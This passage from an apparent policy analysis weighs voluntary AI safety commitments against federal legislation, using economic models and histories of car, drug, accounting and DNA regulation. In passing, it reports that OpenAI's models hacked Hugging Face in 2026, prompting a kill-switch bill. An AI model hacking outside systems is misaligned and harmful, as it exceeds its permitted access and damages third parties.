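The threat of legislation is three times as large in the third row as in the first, yet the company accepts a weaker standard. A larger threat improves voluntary behaviour only as long as voluntary compliance makes a law less likely.

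The table assumes that a law would make the company's voluntary spending worthless. If the voluntary work counted fully towards compliance, the limit in the third row would rise from 3.9 to about 5.5, because the company would no longer risk paying twice. An auditor hired for the accord could probably also do the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act. Congress could therefore encourage voluntary work now by announcing which parts of it a future law would recognise.

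The election probably made legislation more likely whether or not the companies cooperate. Many voters were angry about electricity bills, and a Democrat who wants to show them action on AI has a reason to pass a bill even if every signer hires an excellent auditor. Other lawmakers agree with Wheeler that decisions about the public interest need public authority, so they would want a statute even if the companies kept every promise. If everyone in Congress thought this way, cooperating would not reduce the chance of legislation, and the companies would gain nothing from it.

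A conditional threat would work better. A committee chair could announce support for compulsory audits unless the six companies publish their auditors' findings by June. The companies would then have a reason to publish, if they believed the chair would drop the bill in return. But the chair would find it hard to promise this on behalf of Congress, because many of its 535 members have bills of their own.

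A threat of legislation that ruins self-regulation may still be good for the public if a decent law is reasonably likely to pass. In the third row, a law with a standard of 10 passes half the time and the company's own standard of 3.9 applies the rest of the time, so safety averages about 7. That is better than the 5.5 in the first row, where the company avoids the law entirely.

It is unclear whether the threatened law would be a good one. *Allocating Law-Making Powers*, a theoretical comparison of self-regulation with government regulation, finds that self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient as populism and political polarisation increase. Both are high in the United States. This supports leaving some of the rule-writing to industry, but voters may not accept that, because the populism that makes a bad law more likely also makes them less willing to trust six rich companies.

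A company may also limit its voluntary measures to avoid attracting regulators' attention. In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell considers a company that could comply cheaply with a future law. Doing a lot voluntarily reduces the risk of a law, but it also reveals the company's low compliance costs, so regulators may enforce the law more strictly against it if one passes anyway. If the company does only a little, it looks like the rest of the industry and can ask for flexibility later.

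This can matter a lot when a law is likely. Suppose the company in the third row expects its openness to raise what the law would cost it from 150 to 180. Half of 180 is 90, which already equals the full expected cost of refusing, so the company will do nothing voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, has published what its new monitoring costs, so any agency that later wants to require such monitoring knows that OpenAI can afford it. Lawmakers who want companies to disclose this kind of information should be careful not to punish them for doing so.

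### Doing enough to keep opponents at home

Companies can also act alone, before any regulator offers them a deal. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studies companies that restrain themselves to discourage people from campaigning for a law.

Campaigning for a law is expensive because supporters have to organise, learn about the subject and lobby. If the law would be worth 100 to them and the campaign would cost 40, they will campaign. But if companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 65, the law would add only 35, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies then avoid the law by providing about two-thirds of its benefits.

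Economists usually study how an established company keeps competitors out of its market by making entry unprofitable, but Maxwell and colleagues point out that a company can discourage political opponents by making them better off. This is a fairly benign way to oppose a law, because the public gets much of the benefit and everyone saves the cost of a political fight.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a proxy. Higher membership was associated with lower toxic releases, and they concluded that the threat had led companies to clean up.

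The result supports the theory, but it could have other causes. Conservationists also boycott products, sue polluters and complain to local newspapers, any of which might persuade a factory to pollute less. The test is better evidence that companies respond to organised opponents than that they respond to the threat of a law.

This strategy works best before opponents have paid to organise, and by December 2026 groups such as Public First had already spent a lot. If the campaigners in the example had already spent 30 of their 40, finishing the campaign would cost only 10, and the companies would have to provide benefits worth more than 90 to stop them. A set of promises from AI companies that might have prevented a campaign in 2023 may therefore be much too small to end one now.

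### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Toxic releases are easy to count in pounds, but most people cannot tell whether an AI company has become safer, so they may respond to its announcement instead. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested how voluntary promises affect support for strict environmental laws among voters, activists and government officials.

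The researchers recruited the activists in two ways. In late 2013, they surveyed 2,374 members, donors and other supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation. They also helped sponsor an online petition for action on climate change and later emailed 10,710 of its signers, about 16% of whom clicked through. In addition to the activists, they surveyed the American public and two samples of government officials.

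People first said whether they supported a strict law. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies had voluntarily taken some smaller step, and repeated the question. The step was either "broad", with every company taking part, or "narrow", with only half of them, and either "deep" or "shallow". The exact wording is in their *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018).

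| Issue | Strict law | Shallow promise | Deep promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban them | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Bluefin tuna | Ban sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| New cars | Require 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified food | Ban it | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
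| Neonics, a type of insecticide | Ban them | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
| Wind turbines | Ban them where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the promises labeled shallow deserved the label. One was a promise of 40 miles per gallon, when the government already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 by 2020. That was not very impressive, although it applied to every car, not just the average.

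All three groups became less keen on the strict laws after hearing about fairly modest promises, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. In simulations based on the experiments, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary promise (Malhotra 2019). A broad but shallow promise cut this to 16%, and a broad and deep one to 4%. When only half the companies took part, even a deep promise apparently made little difference.

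Getting every company to promise a little removed 52 percentage points, and getting them to promise a lot removed only 12 more. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". A company that wants to avoid a law would do better to recruit its competitors to a weak scheme than to run a strict one alone. For the accord, this means that signing up Amazon and Microsoft might do more to protect the industry from Congress than defining "robust", although a definition would probably do more for safety.

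There is good reason not to apply these numbers directly to AI. The researchers asked people to assume the companies had kept their promises, so nobody had to wonder whether the recycled plastic was really recycled. People do not make that assumption about AI companies, especially after the summer's incidents.

The strict laws in the experiments were also mostly bans, which went well beyond what the companies had promised. Someone might easily accept recycled bottles as a substitute for a ban on plastic, but a promise of voluntary audits is a much weaker reason to oppose compulsory ones. The promise may even help the bill's supporters, who can argue that the companies have admitted that audits are useful and affordable. The accord is therefore more likely to reduce support for the Sanders ban on superintelligence than for the FRONTIER Act.

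The accord did not satisfy some politicians. Warner asked the Senate that day to pass his bill, and Hawley called for mandatory testing. But both had wanted stricter rules for some time, and a voluntary promise mostly influences people who are undecided.

A voluntary promise can delay a law even if it doesn't prevent one. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts affect each other, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. An undecided senator in early 2027 can reasonably ask to see the first audit reports before voting on a bill. The accord sets no deadline for those reports, so the companies could delay the vote by several months just by letting their auditors work slowly.

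### When self-policing companies actually improve

The threat of legislation may persuade a company to sign a promise without making it do what it promised. Some of the most useful evidence on this comes from American factories.

The Environmental Protection Agency ran a programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether facilities that used it policed themselves better. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), they found that facilities that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of those facilities. The evidence for both effects was strong at facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either at facilities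 with a history of violations.

This is fairly reassuring about the regulators, who seem to have relaxed only where it was safe. They could do so because they had compliance records. Nobody has comparable records for AI developers, so an official who wanted to give careful developers more freedom would have to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, plus a few reviews by evaluators such as METR.

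Short and Toffel later studied why some facilities keep their commitments to self-regulate and others do not. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were again less likely to improve.

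Short and Toffel's finding about threats is compatible with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a threat determines what a company agrees to do. The model assumes that the company then keeps its agreement, and Short and Toffel studied whether companies did. A manager who signs because a regulator has threatened the company may look for the cheapest way to appear compliant, while one who volunteers has probably already decided that the work is worth doing.

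The threats also differed. The companies Segerson and Miceli describe fear a new law, whereas the facilities Short and Toffel studied were already subject to one and faced penalties under it. In AI, the closest equivalent to those penalties is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. If a company signed the accord mainly because it feared similar treatment, Short and Toffel's results suggest that it will do less of what it promised.

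Cause and effect are hard to separate in both studies because the factories chose whether to take part. A factory that already planned to install better equipment had more reason to volunteer, so some of the improvement might have happened without any commitment. This bias would make self-policing look better than it is, so the lack of improvement at the worst factories is more convincing.

The accord most obviously lacks regulatory surveillance. The factories promised to police themselves while inspectors could still visit, test equipment and impose fines. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI provide some surveillance, but surveillance of competitors matters too, and these arrangements cover only two of the six signers.

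A better-staffed CAISI with the right to inspect developers could improve their voluntary behaviour even without the power to write rules. This would be a smaller step than the FRONTIER Act, but it would still need a law because CAISI now tests models only under voluntary agreements.

### Free riding and other companies' accidents

A federal AI law would apply to all frontier developers, so each has a reason to leave the work of preventing it to the others. If five companies behave well enough that Congress doesn't legislate, the sixth avoids the law too, even if it has spent nothing on safety. Segerson and Miceli found that this kind of free riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

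Free riding does not always prevent a voluntary agreement. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that would face a tax unless it cut its total emissions by a set amount. They found that some companies still have an incentive to take part, even when others free ride.

In an example with invented numbers, eight AI developers each face a 60% chance of a law that would cost them 150, an expected cost of 90 each. They can remove the threat if their voluntary standards add up to 48. As before, a standard of level a costs a developer a².

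- If all eight take part, each needs a standard of 6, which costs 36.
- If six take part, each needs a standard of 8, which costs 64. This is still cheaper than 90.
- If only five take part, each needs a standard of 9.6, which costs about 92. They would rather risk the law.

If the group has seven or eight members, any one of them can leave and the rest will carry on. Once it is down to six, another departure would bring back the threat of legislation, so all six stay and the other two contribute nothing. The numbers were chosen to match the accord's six signers and the two big American companies that stayed out, Amazon and Microsoft, so the match is no evidence about why those two did not sign.

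If one factory refuses to reduce its emissions, another can make up for it by reducing its own further, but Anthropic cannot make up for a careless competitor by testing Claude more thoroughly. Free riding is therefore a bigger problem for AI than Dawson and Segerson's result suggests, because an accident at one developer can bring a law for all of them. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed OpenAI's hack, would also bind developers whose models had never hacked anyone.

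Suppose that each of the six signers has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that any such accident would bring a law. A signer that never has an accident still faces a 41% chance that at least one of the other five will. With q at 41% and p at 60%, the strictest standard it will accept falls from 9.5 to about 5.3. In reality Congress is much slower, and no binding federal law had followed the summer's incidents by early December. But accidents at Amazon, Microsoft or a Chinese developer would also count, and the signers have no influence over those.

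A careful company could try to make its competitors be careful too, but the accord gives it little help because the signers have no power over each other. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could discipline its members, and the free-rider problem is one of the best arguments for creating one.

The careful company could also ask for a law. It already pays for most of the safety work that a sensible statute would require, so the statute would cost it little extra and would cost a careless competitor much more. This may be part of why Amodei wants a regulator that can block releases, though he also has safety reasons. The threat of legislation therefore falls mostly on the developers that have spent least on safety. They need the pressure most, but if they resemble the factories with poor records, they may sign a promise and then do little to keep it.

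## Industries whose self-regulation ended in mandatory law

American carmakers, drug companies and accountants once set most of the rules for their own work. Each industry held off a strict federal law for years, but Congress passed one within months of a scandal or disaster. The accord's signers want to avoid the same outcome.

### Cars

In the early 1960s, carmakers decided for themselves how well a car should protect people in a crash. Engineering bodies close to the industry published voluntary standards, and the states dealt with drivers and licences. *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (Weingroff, 2003) describes a network of safety councils and foundations that mostly urged people to drive better. Car companies helped fund some of these groups. According to the lawyer Ralph Nader, the car and insurance industries even paid the salaries of two senior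 staff on the President's Committee for Traffic Safety.

Road deaths rose from about 38,000 in 1961 to about 49,000 in 1965. Deaths per mile driven had almost halved since 1946, but they also began to rise in 1962. In 1964 Congress required safety features in the cars the government bought. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that the manufacturers' association softened the list of required features.

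In January 1966 the Commerce Secretary, John Connor, went to Detroit to warn the car industry. If it showed responsible leadership, he said, there would be "correspondingly less pressure for government action". A conditional threat like this should encourage companies to regulate themselves. Connor was not hostile to the industry, as he had been a director of General Motors.

GM ended whatever chance the car industry had of avoiding mandatory law. In November 1965 Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety, and GM hired private detectives to investigate him. In early March 1966 newspapers reported that the detectives had asked Nader's acquaintances about his private life and had sent women to proposition him. On 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised to a Senate subcommittee on national television. The subcommittee's chairman,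 Abraham Ribicoff, had read the detectives' reports and announced that they had found nothing against Nader.

Carmakers made their last offer of self-regulation in April. John Bugas, a vice president of Ford, proposed that they police their own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. Senators found this unsatisfactory, according to Time magazine. Bugas also suggested that carmakers would have shared safety information if they had not feared antitrust prosecution. The next day the committee's chairman read a letter from the government's antitrust chief, who said he was investigating whether the companies had cooperated to suppress pollution controls. AI companies that want an antitrust exemption for safety work are likely to face similar questions about their cooperation.

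President Lyndon Johnson had asked Congress in March for the power to set safety standards, but not the duty to use it. His officials expected Congress to resist even that, but members complained that it was too weak (Time's *Toward Safer Cars*). The carmakers first wanted no bill, then wanted one that gave the states a large role, and finally accepted mandatory standards when it was too late to get much in return. The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0 in June and the House passed a stricter one by 371 to 0 in August, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, six months after GM admitted to the investigation.

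The law gave the government until 31 January 1967 to issue its first standards for new cars, and another year to revise them. Manufacturers had to tell owners about safety defects. Each violation could cost up to $1,000, with a limit of $400,000 for a related series, which was very little for GM. Carmakers had also persuaded the Senate committee to drop criminal penalties for executives. *Automotive News* still said the law stripped the industry of its freedom. A former GM executive who disliked Nader and the book later said "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety", according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

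### Medicines

A 1906 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against contaminated or mislabelled medicines, but it did not require companies to test new drugs before selling them. The American Medical Association ran a voluntary scheme that reviewed drugs their makers submitted.

By 1933 FDA officials had collected enough dangerous and useless products for an exhibition known as the "Chamber of Horrors", and a bill to replace the 1906 law reached the Senate in June. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the first draft, calls what followed "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Newspapers earned a lot from medicine advertisements and hardly mentioned the bill. *The New York Times* apparently put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The affected industries expected some law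 to pass and tried to keep it narrow. Congress spent much of its time debating who should police advertising and how easily apple growers could challenge limits on pesticide residues.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company's pharmacist had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) reports that the product killed 105 people. The FDA recovered almost all the remaining stock, but its only legal ground for doing so was that the company had called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions in alcohol.

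The deaths got a stalled bill moving and changed what it required. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but was still not acting. Cavers thought the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions, because none of them made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement after the deaths, and it became the most important part of the law.

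*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses this Act to examine the common scholarly belief that new regulation follows tragedies. In the usual account, a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond. The part about public anger fits 1938 rather badly. The deaths shocked people, but Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about the new law five months after it passed. The tragedy seems to have mainly influenced the few members of Congress who were already working on the bill. The Hugging Face hack has had much the same effect so far.

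The drug industry did not make a last offer to regulate itself before the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act passed. The final dispute was with apple growers, who won a weakened version of the court review they wanted. The Senate accepted the final text without debate, the House agreed three days later, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The law required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the company could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

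This left large gaps, which Senator Estes Kefauver began examining in hearings in 1959. He was at least as interested in high drug prices as in safety. In June 1962 industry lawyers met Senate staff and administration officials without him and agreed on a much weaker bill. That agreement lasted about five weeks and was the industry's last successful bargain.

On 15 July *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* explains that Germany and Britain had withdrawn the drug eight months earlier, but most Americans had not heard about it. About 20,000 American patients had nevertheless taken it in an unregulated trial (Embryo Project Encyclopedia's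 *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*).

Congress passed the Drug Amendments unanimously, according to the FDA, and President John F. Kennedy signed them on 10 October. The new law required FDA approval before any drug could be sold, gave the agency 180 days to decide, and let it inspect factories. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but Kefauver had wanted it before the scandal and used the opportunity to get it passed. Senators rejected his plan to bring down prices, according to *The New York Times*'s report on the vote, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*.

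### Accounting

The accountants' system was the most serious attempt at self-regulation of the three. After a series of corporate failures in the 1970s, Congress held hearings on whether to regulate auditors. The profession proposed regulating itself instead, and in 1977 Congress let it try. Firms that audited listed companies agreed to "peer review", in which accountants from another firm tested their quality controls. The profession also funded a separate Public Oversight Board to monitor the programme.

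This arrangement looks like the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, and it lasted for about 25 years. Its design was stronger than the White House accord's because reviewers tested firms against shared standards and a permanent body supervised the reviews. However, the largest firms reviewed each other, and none ever failed a review.

The SEC Historical Society traces the warning signs to 1965, when the oil and mining company Westec collapsed. Similar failures became more common during the internet boom of the late 1990s. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have destroyed documents. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, conducted by Deloitte, another large firm. A reviewer can find a firm's procedures sensible while the firm is approving false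 accounts, and the accord's auditors could make the same mistake.

In January 2002, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt made the last proposal for self-regulation. After talking to the big accounting firms, he proposed a new private body to discipline auditors, which would not require a new law. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the existing system, complained that nobody had consulted it. It voted on 20 January to dissolve itself, and did so on 1 May (Public Oversight Board (2002)). GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), published that month by Congress's auditors, examined the profession's progress on a panel's recommendations for improving self-regulation, which it was still working through.

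Congress passed a strict law only after a second scandal followed Enron. In April the House passed a fairly mild bill by 334 votes to 90, and a tougher Senate bill was in trouble. Then, on 25 June, the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. One month later the House passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

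The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them. It also required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and companies to assess their own financial controls. In the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, Senator Paul Sarbanes describes the main change as a move from peer review to an independent outside body. The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision, so Congress kept some of the old private structure while taking control away from the accountants.

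### How quickly Congress acted

| Law | Trigger | Signed | Time | Bill in Congress before the trigger | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | 25 June 1938 | About 8 months | Yes, since 1933 | Cavers gives no count |
| Drug Amendments | Thalidomide story, 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | 87 days | Yes, since 1961 | Unanimous |
| Motor Vehicle Safety Act | GM's admission, 9 March 1966 | 9 September 1966 | 6 months | Yes, by one week | 76–0 and 371–0 |
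| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | Almost 8 months | No | 99–0 and 423–3 |

How long each law took depends on which event counts as the trigger. The car law took more than nine months counting from Nader's book, and Sarbanes-Oxley took five weeks counting from WorldCom. Historians choose the trigger after they know the result, which makes the path from shock to law look shorter and more direct than it felt to the people involved. For example, supporters of the 1938 law had already been working for more than four years when the elixir reached the shops.

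OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face. By early December, four and a half months later, Congress had not passed a binding law. Congress moved faster in 1962, but it took about eight months to pass the laws of 1938 and 2002. At that pace, an AI law would pass in late March 2027. In all four earlier cases, however, the trigger and the law fell within the same two-year Congress. The AI bills of 2026 will expire on 3 January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them and send them back through committees.

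The Enron scandal may be a better guide to the future of AI self-regulation than thalidomide. Enron's collapse led to outrage, hearings and a modest bill, but Congress passed a strict law only after another scandal. If the Hugging Face hack has a similar effect, AI self-regulation could look fairly secure for months, then end within five weeks of a second scandal.

### What the four laws share

People who compare these cases usually point to a bill that was ready, a victim or culprit the public could identify, an industry that had lost its credibility, and a nearly unanimous vote. The record supports some of this account.

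Having a bill ready clearly helped in 1938 and 1962. But Congress added the main drug provision to the 1938 bill because of the elixir deaths, and nobody had a comparable accounting bill ready before Enron collapsed. Congressional staff can write a bill quickly once members want one. Judging by Kefauver's rule on effectiveness, a ready bill probably influences what Congress passes more than whether it passes anything. This should encourage the FRONTIER Act's sponsors and worry anyone who thinks it is the wrong bill.

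All four cases had a culprit or victims whom the public could recognise, but so do nearly all scandals, including those that change nothing. In 1930 a poisoned patent medicine known as "jake", which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of Americans. Wilcox (2008), in *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, asks why there was so little outrage. Seven years later, under the same weak law, the elixir harmed far fewer people but led to a new law. Many of the elixir's victims were children whose doctors had prescribed it, while many jake drinkers were poor men getting around Prohibition. Sympathy for the victims seems to have mattered more than their number.

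That is a weak point in the case for an early AI law, because the victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly technology companies.

An industry's loss of credibility explains a lot about the 1966 auto safety law and the 2002 accounting law, but much less about the two drug laws. GM had spied on its critic, and Andersen had shredded documents. In June 1938, apple growers still won a concession, and in 1962 the drug companies defeated the price controls they probably feared most. Massengill's conduct disgraced the company, but lawmakers still listened to other businesses. So far, AI developers are closer to the drug companies, because senators still ask for their comments on draft bills even though voters distrust them.

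The last three laws passed by lopsided votes, but those votes are weak evidence of how much agreement there was beforehand. Ninety members of the House voted against its accounting bill in April 2002, and only three voted against a stricter one in July. Once a law is certain to pass, a member gains nothing by voting against safety in an election year. Critics try to stop or change a bill earlier, in committees and private meetings. Cruz's objection to Warner's AI bill therefore does not mean he would vote against a similar bill after a disaster.

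The usual list omits two features that may matter for AI. Johnson and Bush both signed stricter laws than they had first supported, so a president's preference for a light approach can change quickly. But three of the four laws, those of 1938, 1962 and 1966, passed when one party held the White House and both houses of Congress. Only Sarbanes-Oxley passed under divided government, which the United States will have again from January.

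### Whether midterm years matter

The years 1938, 1962, 1966 and 2002 were all midterm election years. This is probably due to coincidence and the choice of cases, so it is weak evidence that midterms pose a greater risk to companies than other elections.

Congress tends to finish major bills in even years because unfinished ones die when its two-year term ends. Even years alternate between midterm and presidential elections. If we assume that such laws pass only in even years, the chance that four of them would all pass in the same type of election year is one in eight. That is not very surprising, and it is even less so when someone has chosen four famous laws out of dozens.

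The pattern does not hold across a wider list of cases. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, tightened the rules on medical devices in 1976, passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, and strengthened toy safety rules in 2008 after companies sold toys with lead paint. All of these were presidential election years. The jake poisonings happened in a midterm year and produced no law.

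An approaching election may plausibly push politicians to act. Johnson, Kennedy, Roosevelt and Bush all signed these laws before November midterms, when every House seat was up for election. But every House seat is also up in presidential years, so this does not explain a pattern specific to midterms. The pattern had a fairly good test in 2026, when the Hugging Face hack became public in July, as the thalidomide story had, with midterms due in November, and Congress did not act. Anyone who took the pattern literally would expect no binding AI law before the next midterms, in 2030.

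### Whether the laws worked, and what they cost

Whether these laws did any good varies by industry, although supporters of regulation often treat passing them as a success in itself.

The car law has the best record. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 3.3 in 1980. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since the rate had also dropped sharply between 1946 and 1961, and roads and emergency medicine kept improving. To isolate the effect of the cars themselves, Charles Kahane, a statistician at the federal road safety agency, estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that safety features had saved about 613,500 lives between 1960 and 2012. That total includes features that companies adopted before the government required them. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved, and they saved many more people after states began requiring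 their use.

The economist Sam Peltzman was much less impressed, arguing in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, which moved some of the deaths to pedestrians. Later research has generally found a smaller effect than he did. The cost was also modest. Marcia Tarbet's *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2004) put it at $839 for an average car of the 2001 model year, which seems very good value given the risk of death in a crash.

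Thalidomide is the strongest evidence that the 1938 drug law worked. Frances Kelsey of the FDA could refuse the application to sell it because the manufacturer had to show the drug was safe, and the FDA knew of only 17 affected births in the United States. But the manufacturer could still hand out pills for "trials" because the law hardly covered experimental use. An AI law that covered only released models would have the same gap.

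The 1962 law is harder to judge. Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he thought patients had lost more from the delay than they had gained from better evidence. His critics replied that new drugs had also become scarcer in other countries and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. The FDA's review of drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 partly supports the critics, because it found that about a thousand products did not work as claimed. But patients who die because a good drug arrives late do not know it, so officials hear much less about them than about patients harmed by a bad drug. A regulator with the power to block AI models would have the same reason to be too cautious.

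Companies' behaviour abroad gives a rough idea of how they would have behaved at home without the law. According to a 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website, drug manufacturers generally made bigger claims and gave less information about hazards in Latin America than in the United States, where they had to meet FDA standards. Concern for their reputation was apparently not enough to make them meet the same standards in both places. This evidence is unusually direct because the same companies were selling the same kind of product under different rules.

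The evidence is weakest for Sarbanes-Oxley. *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 studies by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that research had not established how much of this was due to the law. Costs were high at first, fell later, and weighed most on small companies. The SEC had predicted that the rules on financial controls would cost each company an average of about $91,000 a year, excluding the outside auditor's fee. A 2005 survey of mostly large companies by an association of finance executives found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million.

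The new inspectors find more than the old peer reviewers did. In 2023 they reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately choose risky ones. Even the Cato Institute, which wants to reform the PCAOB, accepts that the earlier system "had failed to detect or prevent massive fraud". Nobody has yet paid for a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and the SEC's cost estimate is a good reason for Congress to try verification on a few companies before setting the rules for all of them.

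## Industries whose self-regulation survived or was put under supervision

A scare does not always lead to a strict federal law. Biologists, nuclear power companies and video game makers kept a large say over their own rules after a scare. Electricity companies and securities dealers kept some say, but under a government supervisor. Chemical makers kept a voluntary scheme that seems to have achieved little in its early years.

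### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use it on a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists feared that the virus's genes could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. One of them, Robert Pollack, spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*), and Berg postponed the experiment.

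In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers, including Berg, asked scientists around the world to pause certain experiments, and they did. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk. The pause was much easier to arrange than one in AI would be today, because most of the researchers worked at universities and few had anything to sell.

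On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines. They bound only scientists with NIH money, although other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. They did not bind companies. Three weeks before the guidelines came out, about 30 industry representatives had met the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, and hesitated to promise compliance, mainly because they wanted to protect trade secrets, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (1981), which advised Congress on technology.

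#### The fight in Cambridge

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing on Harvard's plan for a new DNA laboratory. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by four months.

The council also appointed a citizens' board, which heard 75 hours of testimony. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* says the board unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made those rules law in February 1977. Mayor Alfred Vellucci voted for them along with everyone else after his proposal for a complete ban failed (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Harvard's scientists resented the delay, but they could work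 under the new law, which applied to everyone in the city.

#### Why the federal bills failed

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on DNA research in 1977 and 1978. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day (Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*). Kennedy's bill and a House bill from Paul Rogers both got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

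New evidence probably did the most to stop them. In June 1977 about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that laboratory work could not make the standard strain of *E. coli* bacteria cause an epidemic (Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*). Their conclusion covered only that strain, but around 80% of the experiments used it. Other researchers reported that bacteria and higher organisms exchange genes in nature, which made the technique look less novel.

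Scientists made sure that Congress heard about the reassuring reports, which they circulated widely, some still in draft. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist. Not everyone found the new evidence convincing. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said the NIH was weakening its rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", as quoted in Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*.

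Preemption was also disputed. Harvard, which had just been through the Cambridge moratorium, wanted federal rules to override local ones. Rogers's bill did that, but Kennedy wanted to let cities be stricter, and Senate aides doubted that Kennedy's bill could pass without some override. The AI bills face the same argument today. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) adds that the chairmen of the House committee and of the subcommittee handling the bill disliked each other.

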